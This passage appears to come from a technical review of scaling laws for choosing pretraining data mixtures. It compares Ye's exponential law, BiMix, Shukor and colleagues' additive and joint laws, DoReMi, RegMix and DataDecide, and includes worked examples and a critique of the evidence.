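The law also implies that the best mix for a single target domain consists entirely of one training domain, because the exponent is linear in the weights and is therefore lowest when one domain has all the weight. Blends become useful only when the target covers several domains. For such targets, Ye and colleagues add up the domains' formulas, each multiplied by its domain's share of the target. If they don't know those shares, as with a collection of user questions, they assume that the target consists of 30 hidden domains and fit the shares too. With seven training domains, this gives about 300 coefficients,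 many of them redundant, to fit to about 20 mixes. The predictions then depend heavily on the fitting method and on the untested mixes lying among tested ones.

The main test used 32 mixes of GitHub, Pile-CC and a books collection. The law was fitted to 24 of them and used to predict the losses for the other eight. The average error was 0.008 on web text and 0.007 on books, or about a quarter of one per cent. Guessing the midpoint gave errors of 0.10 and 0.13. On code, where losses ranged from about 1 to 3, the error was 0.037, against 0.88 for the midpoint. Another formula, with a separate exponential term for each domain, did about as well but needed seven coefficients per domain instead of five. The data therefore support a smooth curve of roughly this shape more than this exact equation.

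*Aioli* (2024) independently checked the law by fitting it to completed runs in six data settings, where it explained 99 per cent of the variation on average. Adding a new source still requires new coefficients and new runs. *Domain2Vec* (2025) partly avoids this by describing every dataset as a blend of the same "meta-domains" and fitting the law to those. With enough training mixes, its predicted ranking of held-out mixes had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual ranking.

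### An example with two domains

Suppose that a lab trains on web text and code, and that the fit gives these made-up formulas:

L_web = 2.4 + 1.0 × exp(−1.5h_web − 0.3h_code)

L_code = 0.9 + 2.0 × exp(−0.5h_web − 3.0h_code)

The target is 80 per cent web text and 20 per cent code, so the quantity to minimise is 0.8 × L_web + 0.2 × L_code. For a mix with 30 per cent code, the exponent for web text is −1.5 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3 = −1.14, which gives a loss of 2.4 + 0.320 = 2.720. The exponent for code is −0.5 × 0.7 − 3.0 × 0.3 = −1.25, which gives 0.9 + 0.573 = 1.473. Doing the same for two other mixes gives:

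| Share of code | Loss on web text | Loss on code | Loss on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.652 | 1.845 | 2.490 |
| 30% | 2.720 | 1.473 | 2.470 |
| 50% | 2.807 | 1.248 | 2.495 |

The middle mix is the best of the three. To find the best of all, set the derivative with respect to h_code to zero:

0.8 × 1.2 × exp(−1.5 + 1.2h_code) = 0.2 × 2.0 × 2.5 × exp(−0.5 − 2.5h_code)

The solution is h_code = 0.28. The lab should train on more code than the target contains, because an extra token of code lowers the loss on code quickly and raises the loss on web text only slightly.

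The example also shows how accurate the formula has to be. Going from 10 to 30 per cent code lowers the loss on the target by 0.020, or 0.8 per cent. The losses at 10 and 50 per cent code differ by 0.2 per cent, so a formula with a mean relative error of 0.2 per cent could easily put those two mixes in the wrong order. Such a mistake matters little near the optimum, since 28 and 30 per cent code give almost the same loss.

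Ye and colleagues used the two-domain law to estimate how much new data a developer can add to an existing model before it gets worse at what it could already do. They took a 70-million-parameter model partly trained on the Pile and continued training it on four mixes of the Pile and Python code. They then used the fitted law to calculate the share of Python at which the loss on the Pile would stay at its starting value, and a run at that share confirmed the prediction.

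### From small runs to a large one

So far the law holds only for one model size and one token count. Fitting it directly at full scale would mean training the full-size model 20 times or more. Ye and colleagues also found that the ranking of mixes shifted with scale, so they did not want to choose the best mix for small models and simply reuse it. Instead they used ordinary scaling laws to predict each mix's loss at the larger scale, and fitted the mixing law to the predictions:

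1. Train models of 70, 160, 305 and 410 million parameters on each of 20 mixes for 30,000 steps, or 30 billion tokens.
2. For each mix and size, fit a power law to the loss over the course of training and extend it to 100,000 steps.
3. For each mix, fit a power law in model size to the four results and extend it to 1 billion parameters.
4. Fit the exponential law to the 20 predicted losses and search it for the best mix.

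The training data came from RedPajama, a public collection with seven domains, and the target was the Pile. Ye and colleagues then trained the 1-billion-parameter model on the chosen mix for 100 billion tokens. It reached the final loss of a model trained on the default mix after 73 per cent of the steps, and they estimate that the default-mix model would have needed 48 per cent more steps to match the final loss of the chosen-mix model. The chosen mix also gave a lower loss than the mixes from two earlier methods.

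The procedure works only if every mix follows its own smooth power law well past the end of the small runs. The exponents can differ between mixes, which is an advantage over laws that fix them, but they come from small models, as Kaplan's did. The errors also have to be smaller than the differences in loss between mixes, or at least the same for every mix. In Ye's tests, extending the curves from 30,000 to 100,000 steps gave an average error of 0.02, several times the error of the mixing law itself on web text. The final predictions were all too low, but an error that all the mixes share doesn't change which one is best.

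The method also assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the weights. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes a theoretical case in which it doesn't. A model of limited capacity trains on web text and a smaller source full of facts, with no overlap between the two. Below a certain weight for the facts, using all the capacity for web text gives the lowest total loss, so the best possible model learns none of the facts. Above that weight, it starts to learn them. A smooth formula fitted to mixes on one side of the threshold would not predict this change.

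The small runs also take too much compute. By the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, they took about six times as much as the 1-billion-parameter run they were meant to plan. Ye and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to between a fiftieth and a fifth of the main run if the scaling laws can extrapolate over a hundredfold to a thousandfold increase in compute. In separate tests, they extrapolated the law for steps by a factor of 6 and the law for model size by a factor of 72, but they did not test a full mixing pipeline over such a range.

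### BiMix: fewer coefficients and no interactions

Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BIMIX*, went the other way and left the other domains out of the formula:

L_i = (A_i/h_i^γ_i) × (B_i/D^β_i + C_i)

The second bracket is Hoffmann's token term plus a constant, and the first scales the whole loss according to the domain's own weight. This is close to the simplest guess, except that the weight has its own exponent γ, so halving the weight doesn't have the same effect as halving the token count. Other domains matter only because a larger share for them leaves less for domain i. The formula still gives an infinite loss at a weight of zero, and Ge and colleagues do not claim that it works for domains outside the training mix or at extreme weights. Their weights ran from 0.07 to 73 per cent.

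BiMix has the advantage of far fewer coefficients to fit. It needs five per domain, or 110 for the 22 domains of the Pile, while the exponential law needs 528 at a single token count. Ge and colleagues suggest that two mixes might be enough to fit BiMix.

In the abstract, they report a mean relative error below 0.2 per cent, but this is little evidence that the formula can predict the loss of an unseen mix. They recorded the loss every 5 billion tokens during training on a given mix, fitted the formula to all the measurements but the last, and predicted the last one. This tests whether the formula can extend a training curve by 5 per cent.

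In the relevant test, the formula was fitted to four mixes and checked on two others, using a model of about 280 million parameters. R² averaged 0.97 on the Pile, with 0.79 for the worst domain, and 0.99 on SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. These values cover the whole of each run, so much of the variation that the formula explains is the ordinary fall in loss during training, which is the same for any reasonable mix. However, the formula correctly predicted which of the two new mixes would end with the lower average loss on each dataset.

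| | Exponential law | BiMix |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Every domain's weight can affect the loss on every other | Only the domain's own weight and the token count matter |
| Coefficients for 7 domains | 63 at one token count | 35 at any token count |
| Mixes in the main fit | 20 to 24 | 4 |
| Result on unseen mixes | Average error of 0.007 to 0.037 in the loss | Average R² of 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Largest model in the fit | 410 million parameters | About 280 million |
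| Largest model trained on the chosen mix | 1 billion | 1 billion |

The two sets of results on unseen mixes are not comparable, because one measures the size of the error and the other the share of variation explained. Ge and colleagues did train a 1-billion-parameter model on each method's recommended mix. The model trained on their own mix reached the baseline's final loss in 80,000 steps, compared with 160,000 for the one trained on Ye's. But Ye and colleagues had optimised for the Pile, so some of the gap may come from the different target. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) compares both formulas with RegMix, a linear regression on the mixture weights, and with a law from *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) that also includes model size.

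### Medical scans: transfer in one direction

Lee, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging*, tried to predict mixes without training any. Their six domains were abdominal CT, abdominal MRI, two kinds of brain MRI, and CT and PET scans of the head and neck. The network learned by filling in missing parts of each scan, and the loss was its reconstruction error. Their law is the simplest guess with one addition:

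L_i = E_i + B_i/(τ_i1 h_1 D + τ_i2 h_2 D + … + τ_i6 h_6 D)^β_i

Here D counts scans instead of tokens, and τ_ij is the value of one scan from domain j for learning domain i, relative to a scan from domain i itself. The sum in the bracket is the effective number of scans from domain i. Setting every τ between different domains to zero gives back the simplest guess. Transfer can differ by direction. By the paper's figures, one scan from the second kind of brain MRI is worth 0.49 of an abdominal CT scan, while an abdominal CT scan is worth 0.35 of one of those MRI scans.

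Six domains need 48 coefficients. Lee and colleagues got them by training on one domain at a time and measuring the loss on all six, at several values of D. They then used the fitted law to choose a mix, with a minimum weight of 5 per cent. At 100,000 scans it put 56 per cent of the training into PET, which gains little from the other domains, 24 per cent into abdominal CT, and the minimum into everything else. They compared this mix with three others by average loss:

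| How they chose the mix | 50,000 scans | 100,000 scans | 200,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law with transfer | 0.0451 | 0.0264 | 0.0224 |
| Equal weights | 0.0671 | 0.0345 | 0.0228 |
| In proportion to available data | 0.0712 | 0.0365 | 0.0233 |
| Same law, without transfer | 0.0799 | 0.0399 | 0.0283 |

The last row is the simplest guess, and from 50,000 scans upwards it gave a worse mix than equal weights. The law with transfer gave the best mix at every size, although by 200,000 scans it was only slightly better than equal weights. Lee and colleagues also fitted the law on up to 100,000 scans and predicted the average loss at 200,000 with an error of about 1 per cent.

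However, Lee and colleagues' own figures suggest that the law is not the reason for the gain. At 100,000 scans, their mix gave abdominal CT 28 per cent fewer effective scans than the mix in proportion to available data. The formula therefore predicts a higher loss on abdominal CT, but the measured loss was 24 per cent lower. The loss also moved against the prediction in four other domains, and only PET moved in the predicted direction. Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the ratios of effective scans and the ratios of losses, but a correlation can be high even when most of the predictions are in the wrong direction, and PET is far from the other five points. Training on several kinds of scan together may have effects that no single-domain run can reveal. Lee and colleagues list this as a limitation, since their law adds up the contributions of the domains.

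## Can one formula cover model size, token count and mix together?

The exponential law holds only for a fixed model size and token count, and BiMix leaves out model size. But a lab planning a large run has to choose N, D and h together. Shukor and colleagues tried to cover all three with one formula. They started from Hoffmann's law and examined which of its constants must change with the mix.

### Two ways to put the mix into Hoffmann's law

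In its most general form, their law is Hoffmann's with constants that belong to one training mix h and one target:

L(N, D, h) = E_h + A_h/N^α_h + B_h/D^β_h

The target can be one of the training domains or a dataset that the models never train on. A lab fits a separate law for each target.

In the additive law, only the floor E_h depends on the mix:

L = E + 1/(C_1 h_1^γ_1 + … + C_k h_k^γ_k) + A/N^α + B/D^β

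Here k is the number of training domains, C_i measures how much domain i helps with the target, and γ_i sets how that help grows with the domain's weight. The law has 5 + 2k coefficients per target, or 19 for seven domains.

In a made-up example, a model trains on code and web text, and code is the target. C is 10 for code and 2 for web text, and both γ are 0.5. With no code in the mix, the second term of the formula is 0.50. With 10 per cent code it is 1/(10 × √0.1 + 2 × √0.9), or 0.20, and with 40 per cent code it is 0.13. Unlike BiMix, the formula gives a finite loss for a domain with zero weight. Because a γ below 1 makes the first few per cent of a domain count the most, a blend can be the best mix even for a single target, which the exponential law rules out. In this example, 96 per cent code and 4 per cent web text gives 0.098, slightly less than the 0.100 of pure code. The difference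 between the laws seldom mattered in practice, because the fitted laws typically put all the weight on the target when it was one of the training domains.

The joint law keeps the same floor and also lets A and B depend on the mix:

A_h = (a_1 h_1 + … + a_k h_k)^p

B_h = (b_1 h_1 + … + b_k h_k)^q

The joint law has 5 + 4k coefficients for k domains, or 33 for seven. If all the a's are equal, all the b's are equal, and p and q are 1, then A_h and B_h are constants and the joint law reduces to the additive law. The exponents α and β are the same for every mix.

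### When the best mix depends on scale

Take two mixes, h and h′, and compare their losses under the additive law at the same N and D. The terms for size and tokens cancel. Writing S(h) for the sum in the denominator of the mix term, we get

L(N, D, h) − L(N, D, h′) = 1/S(h) − 1/S(h′)

The right-hand side contains neither N nor D, so the gap between any two mixes, and therefore their order, is the same at every scale. The best mix for a model with 100 million parameters is also the best for one with 100 billion. The form of the equation implies this whatever data it is fitted to, so a fitted additive law is no evidence that the best mix is actually independent of scale.

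Under the joint law, the gap has two more terms:

L(N, D, h) − L(N, D, h′) = 1/S(h) − 1/S(h′) + (A_h − A_h′)/N^α + (B_h − B_h′)/D^β

The extra terms can outweigh the difference in floors when N and D are small, but they shrink as N and D grow. A mix that models learn from quickly can therefore give lower loss than another mix in small runs but higher loss in large ones.

Suppose that, for a model of fixed size and with D in billions of tokens, mix 1 has a loss of 2.00 + 2/√D and mix 2 has a loss of 2.10 + 1/√D. Mix 2 has the higher floor but the smaller token penalty:

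| Tokens (billions) | Loss with mix 1 | Loss with mix 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 2.35 |
| 25 | 2.40 | 2.30 |
| 36 | 2.33 | 2.27 |
| 100 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 400 | 2.10 | 2.15 |

Mix 2 is better until the two tie at 100 billion tokens, and mix 1 is better after that. A lab that chose mix 2 based on small runs could not make up for the mistake by training on more tokens, because mix 2 never gets down to 2.10. Chen and colleagues describe a similar pattern in real data, where code and mathematics speed up learning when there are few tokens, and more varied web text becomes more important as the token count grows.

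An additive law cannot represent the crossing, and its errors on small runs may be too small to reveal this. A least-squares fit to both mixes at 16 and 36 billion tokens, with the exponent known to be 0.5, gives 2.104 + 1.5/√D for mix 1 and 1.996 + 1.5/√D for mix 2, where D is in billions of tokens. The fit is within 1 per cent of the true loss on all four runs. At 400 billion tokens, it predicts 2.18 for mix 1 and 2.07 for mix 2, but mix 1 actually has the lower loss.

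The additive law also gives every mix the same best number of tokens per parameter, because only the loss floor depends on the mix. Under the joint law, that number can differ between mixes by a constant factor, but N and D still grow at the same rates for every mix. Shared growth rates fit the results for web text, but not the different rates that Luo and colleagues found for code.

Shukor and colleagues interpret the floor as the loss of an infinitely large model trained on unlimited data, made up of the unpredictability of the target itself plus a penalty because the training mix differs from the target. But the mix may matter very little in that limit. Unlimited text that is 10 per cent code contains unlimited code, so a perfect learner would end up predicting code about as well as if the share had been 40 per cent. It would do worse only at the start of a text, where it would expect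 code less often until it recognised what it was reading. If the domains don't overlap, this adds ln(0.4/0.1), or about 1.4, to the loss once per code text, which is about 0.0014 per token in a text of 1,000 tokens. Much of the mix penalty in the fitted floor may therefore shrink with scale, but too slowly for small runs to show it. The floors are safer as a summary of results within the fitted range than as a forecast for far larger models.

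### What they trained

Shukor and colleagues tested both laws on three kinds of model. They trained text models on the seven domains of SlimPajama. They trained multimodal models on plain text, web pages that mix text and images, and captioned images. They trained vision models on four collections of captioned images of varying quality, one with synthetic captions. For each kind, they fitted the laws to small models and checked the predictions on larger ones.

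| | Text | Text and images | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the models in the fit | 412 million to 1.4 billion | 106 to 932 million | 89 to 531 million |
| Tokens in the fit | 4 to 46 billion | 20 to 100 billion | 17 to 170 billion |
| Mixes at each model size | 20 to 60 | 30 to 34 | 15 to 32 |
| Largest test of the predicted loss | 3 billion parameters, 4 mixes | 8 billion parameters, 4 mixes | 1.1 billion parameters, 8 mixes |
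| Compute for the fit | 2.5 × 10^22 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| Compute for the largest single run | 6.3 × 10^21 | 7.7 × 10^21 | 2.2 × 10^21 |

The compute figures are estimates from C ≈ 6 × N × D, assuming that every mix ran once to the longest token count for its model size. By these estimates, the fit took four to six times as much compute as the largest run. For text, the largest run trained one of the 7-billion-parameter models described below.

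A lab could fit the laws with fewer mixes. Shukor and colleagues refitted them on random subsets of the mixes and found that about 10 were enough for three or four domains and about 20 for six or eight. For six and eight domains they fitted and tested on a single model size, so that result does not cover extrapolation to larger models. With 20 mixes at each of the four text sizes, the fit would still have used about two and a half times the compute of the 7-billion-parameter run. The full text fit is easier to justify for a much larger model, since it would add 4 per cent to the compute of a run 100 times as compute-intensive as the 7-billion-parameter one. But a lab would then be extrapolating to about 1,600 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, compared with 16 times for the 7-billion-parameter model.

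Two design choices reduced the compute needed. The researchers trained most models with a constant learning rate, so the loss partway through a run could be treated as the final loss of a shorter run. Each run then gave data points at many token counts, whereas a run with a decaying learning rate gives only one. They also took the mixes from an evenly spaced grid with a minimum weight of 0.1 per domain, so with seven domains no weight could exceed 0.4.

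### How close the predictions came

On text, they compared predicted and measured losses for the 3-billion-parameter models:

| Target domain | Error of the additive law | Error of the joint law |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| StackExchange | 0.36% | 0.47% |
| Common Crawl | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| Books | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| GitHub | 1.17% | 2.51% |
| arXiv papers | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Wikipedia | 4.45% | 2.09% |
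| Average | 1.39% | 1.30% |

The joint law has the lower average error only because of arXiv and Wikipedia. The additive law was more accurate on the other five domains, and without Wikipedia its average error is 0.89 per cent, compared with 1.17 for the joint law. Because of its extra coefficients, the joint law necessarily fitted the small models better on every domain, but on these five the coefficients probably fitted some noise. An interaction between mix and scale may still exist in the text data, but four mixes at one larger size are too few to establish it. As with the earlier laws, the average error also doesn't show whether a law ranks the mixes correctly.

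The evidence for an interaction is stronger in the multimodal runs. The additive and joint laws were almost equally accurate at 2.3 billion parameters. At 8 billion, the error on plain text was 0.51 per cent for the additive law and 0.32 for the joint law, and on web pages with images it was 0.58 and 0.45. On captioned images the errors were close, at 1.23 and 1.17 per cent. If mix and scale interact, the additive law should lose accuracy relative to the joint law as models get further from those used in the fit, and it did so on two of the three domains.

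The joint law's error was between 0.6 and 1.2 per cent on three of the four domains, but on the fourth, images with synthetic captions, both laws were off by about 6 per cent.

Shukor and colleagues also tried a simpler law and a more flexible one. The simpler law replaces the mix term with a plain weighted sum of the domain weights, raised to a power. The more flexible "full" law lets α and β vary with the mix as well, so that N and D could grow at different rates for different mixes. These are the average errors on the larger models:

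| | Simple | Additive | Joint | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.70% | 1.39% | 1.30% | 1.21% |
| Text and images | 0.70% | 0.62% | 0.58% | 0.60% |
| Vision | 2.31% | 2.55% | 2.21% | 2.04% |

Letting the exponents vary gained about a tenth of a percentage point on text and nothing on multimodal data. This agrees with earlier evidence that growth rates are similar across general text. It does not settle the dispute over code, because the grid caps every domain at 40 per cent and so includes no mix that is mostly code.

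At a single scale, the form of the additive law predicted loss more accurately than its rivals. Shukor and colleagues trained 200-million-parameter models on four domains of the Pile, fitted each formula to 25 mixes and predicted the loss for 59 others. The average error was 0.17 per cent for the additive law, 0.33 per cent for Ye's exponential law and 1.1 per cent for RegMix. In a similar test that also varied the token count, the error was 0.19 per cent for the additive law and 1.2 per cent for BiMix.

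### What the chosen mixes achieved

Choosing a mix takes little compute once a lab has fitted the laws. To choose a mix for several targets at once, Shukor and colleagues add up the laws, much as Ye and colleagues did, and search for the h with the lowest total. They did this for text with the additive law and then trained four models of 7 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each. One used SlimPajama's natural weights, which are proportional to the size of each domain, and another used equal weights for all seven domains. The third used the mix with the lowest predicted average loss over the seven domains. The fourth used the mix with the lowest predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality alignment dataset that was not in the training data.

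| | Natural weights | Equal weights | Best for average loss | Best for OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 52.2% | 14.3% | 12.1% | 36.9% |
| C4 | 26.7% | 14.3% | 25.1% | 27.8% |
| GitHub | 5.2% | 14.3% | 8.0% | 6.6% |
| arXiv papers | 4.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 9.4% |
| Books | 4.2% | 14.3% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Wikipedia | 3.8% | 14.3% | 17.0% | 1.0% |
| StackExchange | 3.3% | 14.3% | 17.9% | 13.5% |
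| Score on MMLU | 25 | 30 | 32 | 37 |
| Median score on the CORE tasks | 52 | 53 | 56 | 58 |

Each of the two optimised mixes gave the lowest loss of the four on its own target, as the law predicted. On the benchmarks, the OpenHermes mix was clearly ahead, scoring 37 on MMLU against 25 for the natural weights with the same compute. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so a model would get 25 by guessing. The OpenHermes mix has much less Common Crawl than the natural one and four times as much StackExchange, which consists of questions and answers and so probably resembles the dialogues in OpenHermes.

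The comparison is limited, though, because neither natural nor equal weights are hard to beat, and it includes no model with a mix that experienced developers had tuned by hand. The OpenHermes mix also lies outside the grid used to fit the law, since four of its seven weights are below 0.1, so the law was extrapolated in mix as well as in scale. It gave Wikipedia a weight of zero, which Shukor and colleagues raised to 1 per cent by hand.

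The multimodal tests compared the mixes from both laws against an equal-weight mix, mixes from earlier projects and random mixes. The joint law gave a separate mix for each model size at 100 billion tokens, while the additive law gave one mix for all sizes. The two laws' mixes performed about equally well, and both did better than the alternatives.

The joint law predicts that larger models do better with more plain text and that web pages with images become less useful as the token count grows, so the best mix changes with scale. The additive law's mix was still close enough over this range, because it was roughly an average of the joint law's mixes across scales and the loss is nearly flat around the best mix. Shukor and colleagues therefore call the additive law the more practical baseline.

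The joint law also limits how far the best mix can move. If N and D both keep growing, A_h/N^α and B_h/D^β go to zero, and the best mix settles at the one with the lowest floor. If a lab holds D fixed and only enlarges the model, B_h/D^β stays constant and the best mix settles somewhere else. When Shukor and colleagues traced these paths for the multimodal data, it made little difference whether D grew in proportion to N or only as its square root, but holding either N or D constant changed the end point.

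The laws for four Pile domains were also used to compute the best training mix for many target blends of those domains. As in the earlier example with web text and code, the best mix differed from the target, except when the target was a single domain.

### Where the evidence is thin

The main fits came from runs with a constant learning rate, unlike most large training runs. Shukor and colleagues repeated the four-domain text experiment with a decaying rate, using 25 mixes and models of 90 to 700 million parameters, and predicted the losses at 1.3 billion parameters. The average error was 0.76 per cent for the additive law and 0.54 per cent for the joint law. The decaying rate changed the additive law's best weights by at most two percentage points, so the schedule seems to matter little for choosing a mix, at least among these four domains. The 7-billion-parameter models were also trained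 with a decaying rate, so they test the mixes derived from the law but not the losses predicted from constant-rate runs.

The laws also assume that every domain has an unlimited supply of fresh text, a point that *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) makes about mixing laws in general. About 21 billion of SlimPajama's 627 billion tokens are from StackExchange. In a run of 150 billion tokens, the mix for the lowest average loss takes 27 billion from StackExchange, so the model must have gone through that domain about 1.3 times. With the same mix, a run ten times as long would go through it about 13 times, and neither law has a term for the falling value of repeated text.

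The most serious gap is probably the small number of mixes tested at the largest sizes. The text predictions were tested on four mixes at 3 billion parameters, about twice the size of the largest model in the fit, and the multimodal predictions on four mixes at 8 billion. These tests cannot rule out a crossing like the one in the example above, particularly between mixes that perform similarly at small scale or for models much larger than those tested.

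Later comparisons by other groups suggest that ignoring scale makes the additive law only slightly worse at the sizes tested. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* compares it with a law in which the domains compete for the model's capacity. The capacity law's mix, adjusted for a larger scale, beat the additive law's mix when the models grew from 200 to 700 million parameters. At 1 billion parameters the two mixes tied, although the additive law had the advantage of a fit that included runs of that size. On 17 domains, the additive law needs 595 coefficients and had an error of 2.2 per cent on unseen mixes, while the capacity law needs 85 and had an error of 1.5 per cent. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (Li, Gu and Zhang, 2026) also reports slightly better benchmark scores from a capacity-based law than from the laws of Shukor and colleagues.

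## Is the best mix for a small model also the best for a large one?

A lab can search for a good mix on a small model, called a proxy model, and then either use the best weights unchanged for the large model or correct them with a mixing law that includes scale. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey that using the weights unchanged assumes that both models rank the candidate mixes in largely the same order.

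A lab doesn't need every possible mix to rank in the same order for a small model and a large one. The best mix could be the same for both even if the bad ones rank differently. If the best mix does shift, using the small model's best mix may raise the large model's loss only slightly, because the loss is nearly flat around its lowest point. In the earlier made-up example with web text and code, the loss was lowest, at 2.470, with 28 per cent code. If a small proxy model had pointed to 35 per cent instead, using that share would raise the loss to 2.473, or about 0.1 per cent, whereas a mix with 10 per cent code has a loss of 2.490.

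We can test separately whether the ranking of mixes, the exact best weights, and a region of good mixes carry over from small models to large ones.

### DoReMi: a small model sets the weights

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, were by their own account the first to show that the losses of a small language model can be used to improve the training mix of a much larger one. Their method has three steps:

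1. Train a small reference model on a default mix.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size. During training, keep comparing its loss on each domain with the reference model's loss, and raise the weights of the domains where the proxy is furthest behind.
3. Average the weights over the whole proxy run and train the large model on a mix with those weights.

The gap between the two losses shows how much the proxy still has to learn from a domain. The gap is small, and the domain gets little weight, when its text is nearly random and both models have a high loss, or when it is very easy and both have a low loss.

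The two small models had 280 million parameters each, and training both took 8 per cent of the compute used to train the final model, which had 8 billion. On the Pile, using the new weights instead of the default ones raised the final model's average accuracy on five tasks by 6.5 percentage points. The model needed 75,000 training steps to match the accuracy that the default weights gave after 200,000. Its loss was lower on all 22 domains, including those whose weights had gone down.

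Xie and colleagues then varied the size of the proxy and kept the final model at 8 billion parameters:

| Source of the weights | Average loss of the 8-billion-parameter model | Loss on its worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pile default | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| 70-million-parameter proxy | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| 150-million-parameter proxy | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| 280-million-parameter proxy | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| 1-billion-parameter proxy | 1.54 | 1.58 |

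The two proxies produced different weights. The 280-million-parameter proxy raised the share of Pile-CC, which is general web text, from 11 to 61 per cent. The 1-billion-parameter proxy instead gave the largest increase to pages linked from Reddit. But every set of weights in the table beat the default on every domain, which supports the claim that a region of good mixes transfers from small models to large ones.

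The largest proxy did not give the best weights, as it should have if the difference in scale were the main obstacle. Xie and colleagues suspect that their weight-adjusting procedure works badly in larger models, since the 1-billion-parameter proxy ended with a higher loss than an ordinary model of its size. In this method, the quality of the search for weights seems to have mattered more than the difference in size between the two models.

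DoReMi does not show whether the exact best weights carry over from a small model to a large one. Its method is designed to find weights that bring the proxy closer to the reference model on the domains where the proxy lags most, rather than the mix that gives the small model its lowest loss. The paper did not measure the best mix at either 280 million or 8 billion parameters.

A second test used a harder baseline, the mix Google had tuned for the dataset behind its GLaM and PaLM models. To choose the weights, Google had trained models on each domain and checked their performance on tasks. Xie and colleagues started from equal weights and ran their method for several rounds, using each round's weights as the default for the next. The final mix had 51 per cent filtered web pages, 22 per cent conversations and 17 per cent books, compared with 42, 27 and 20 per cent in Google's. The second round's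 weights were almost identical to the final ones, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on them was about as accurate as one trained on Google's mix.

### RegMix: do small and large models rank mixes alike?

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, made the ranking assumption explicit and called it rank invariance. They trained 512 models, each with 1 million parameters, on 512 different mixes of 17 Pile domains, using 1 billion tokens per model. They then fitted a regression that predicts the loss on Pile-CC from the domain weights, and used it to rank new mixes. Together, the 512 runs took about 2 per cent of the compute needed to train one 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens.

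The Spearman correlation measures how well the predicted ranking matches the real one. It is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. A regression built from many small decision trees had a correlation of 0.985 for other 1-million-parameter models, 0.986 for 60-million-parameter models and 0.971 for 64 models with 1 billion parameters. The correlation barely fell even though the largest models were a thousand times larger and trained 25 times longer than the models used to fit the regression. A plain linear regression did worse at every size, at 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88, so the form of the regression mattered much more than the change of scale.

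This is the best evidence that rankings carry over, but the mixes were unusually easy to rank. Liu and colleagues drew the weights at random to cover the full range from 0 to 100 per cent of a domain. When the target is web text, a tiny model is enough to show that a mix with plenty of web text beats one made mostly of patents. Developers more often have to choose between two sensible mixes with similar losses, and a high correlation across very different mixes doesn't show that a tiny model can rank those correctly.

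The benchmark results also suggest that much of the lesson from the tiny models was simply to favor web text. Among models with 1 billion parameters, the average score over 14 benchmarks was 45.1 with the Pile's default weights, 46.8 with DoReMi's, and 47.3 with the mix from the regression. Training only on Pile-CC, which is web text, also gave 46.8 and required no search. That is a gain of 1.7 points over the default, compared with 2.2 for the regression's mix.

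Liu and colleagues found that training the tiny models on more than about 250 million tokens hardly improved the predicted ranking of the mixes, while adding more models kept improving it. With the same total compute, 512 models trained on 200 million tokens each gave a better ranking than 128 models trained on 800 million each.

### DataDecide: how often small experiments pick the better corpus

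Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested the ranking claim on corpora that developers use in practice. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora, with 100 tokens per parameter and three random starting points. This took about 820,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. They measured decision accuracy, the share of corpus pairs for which they could use the small models to predict correctly which corpus would give the better 1-billion-parameter model. Guessing would be right half the time.

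Comparisons between models with 150 million parameters identified the better corpus in about 80 per cent of the 300 pairs among 25 corpora, and got about 60 pairs wrong. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so each of these models took about 2 per cent of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter model. Training one small model on each corpus would take a little over half the compute of training one large model.

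For comparison, a Spearman correlation of 0.97 corresponds to getting about 93 per cent of pairs right, if the values are roughly normally distributed. The gap between 80 and 93 per cent probably has several causes. Several of Magnusson's corpora are versions of the same web text with different filters, so many pairs are nearly tied. The score is also the average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, which is noisier than the loss. On most of the benchmarks, runs that differed only in their random start had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points for some corpora. Decision accuracy also counts a wrong choice between two nearly identical corpora as much as one that loses much more accuracy.

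Using small models at a single size cannot reveal that one corpus will overtake another at a larger size. A scaling law can, so Magnusson and colleagues also fitted one to each corpus, with models of at least three sizes:

L(C) = A/C^α + E

They added a curve mapping loss to accuracy and predicted the winner at 1 billion parameters. They tried eight versions of this method, and none picked more winners than ranking the small models did for the same compute. They report that the curves for different corpora often cross, but that real crossings are hard to tell from noise. At these sizes, errors in the extrapolation seem to cancel out whatever the fitted curves gain by allowing for crossings. Any procedure that fits a curve to each candidate mix, as Ye and colleagues do, has the same problem.

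*DataDecide* is less direct evidence about domain weights because only seven of its 25 corpora change the proportions of a fixed set of sources. Four of these remove a source such as code or Reddit from the Dolma 1.7 corpus, and three blend Dolma 1.7 with filtered web text in different shares. The other corpora differ mainly in where the text came from and how strictly it was filtered. The largest models also have only 1 billion parameters.

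### AutoScale: the best weights drift as training gets longer

*AutoScale* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that the best weights for the seven domains of RedPajama changed across several token counts. The model had 774 million parameters throughout.

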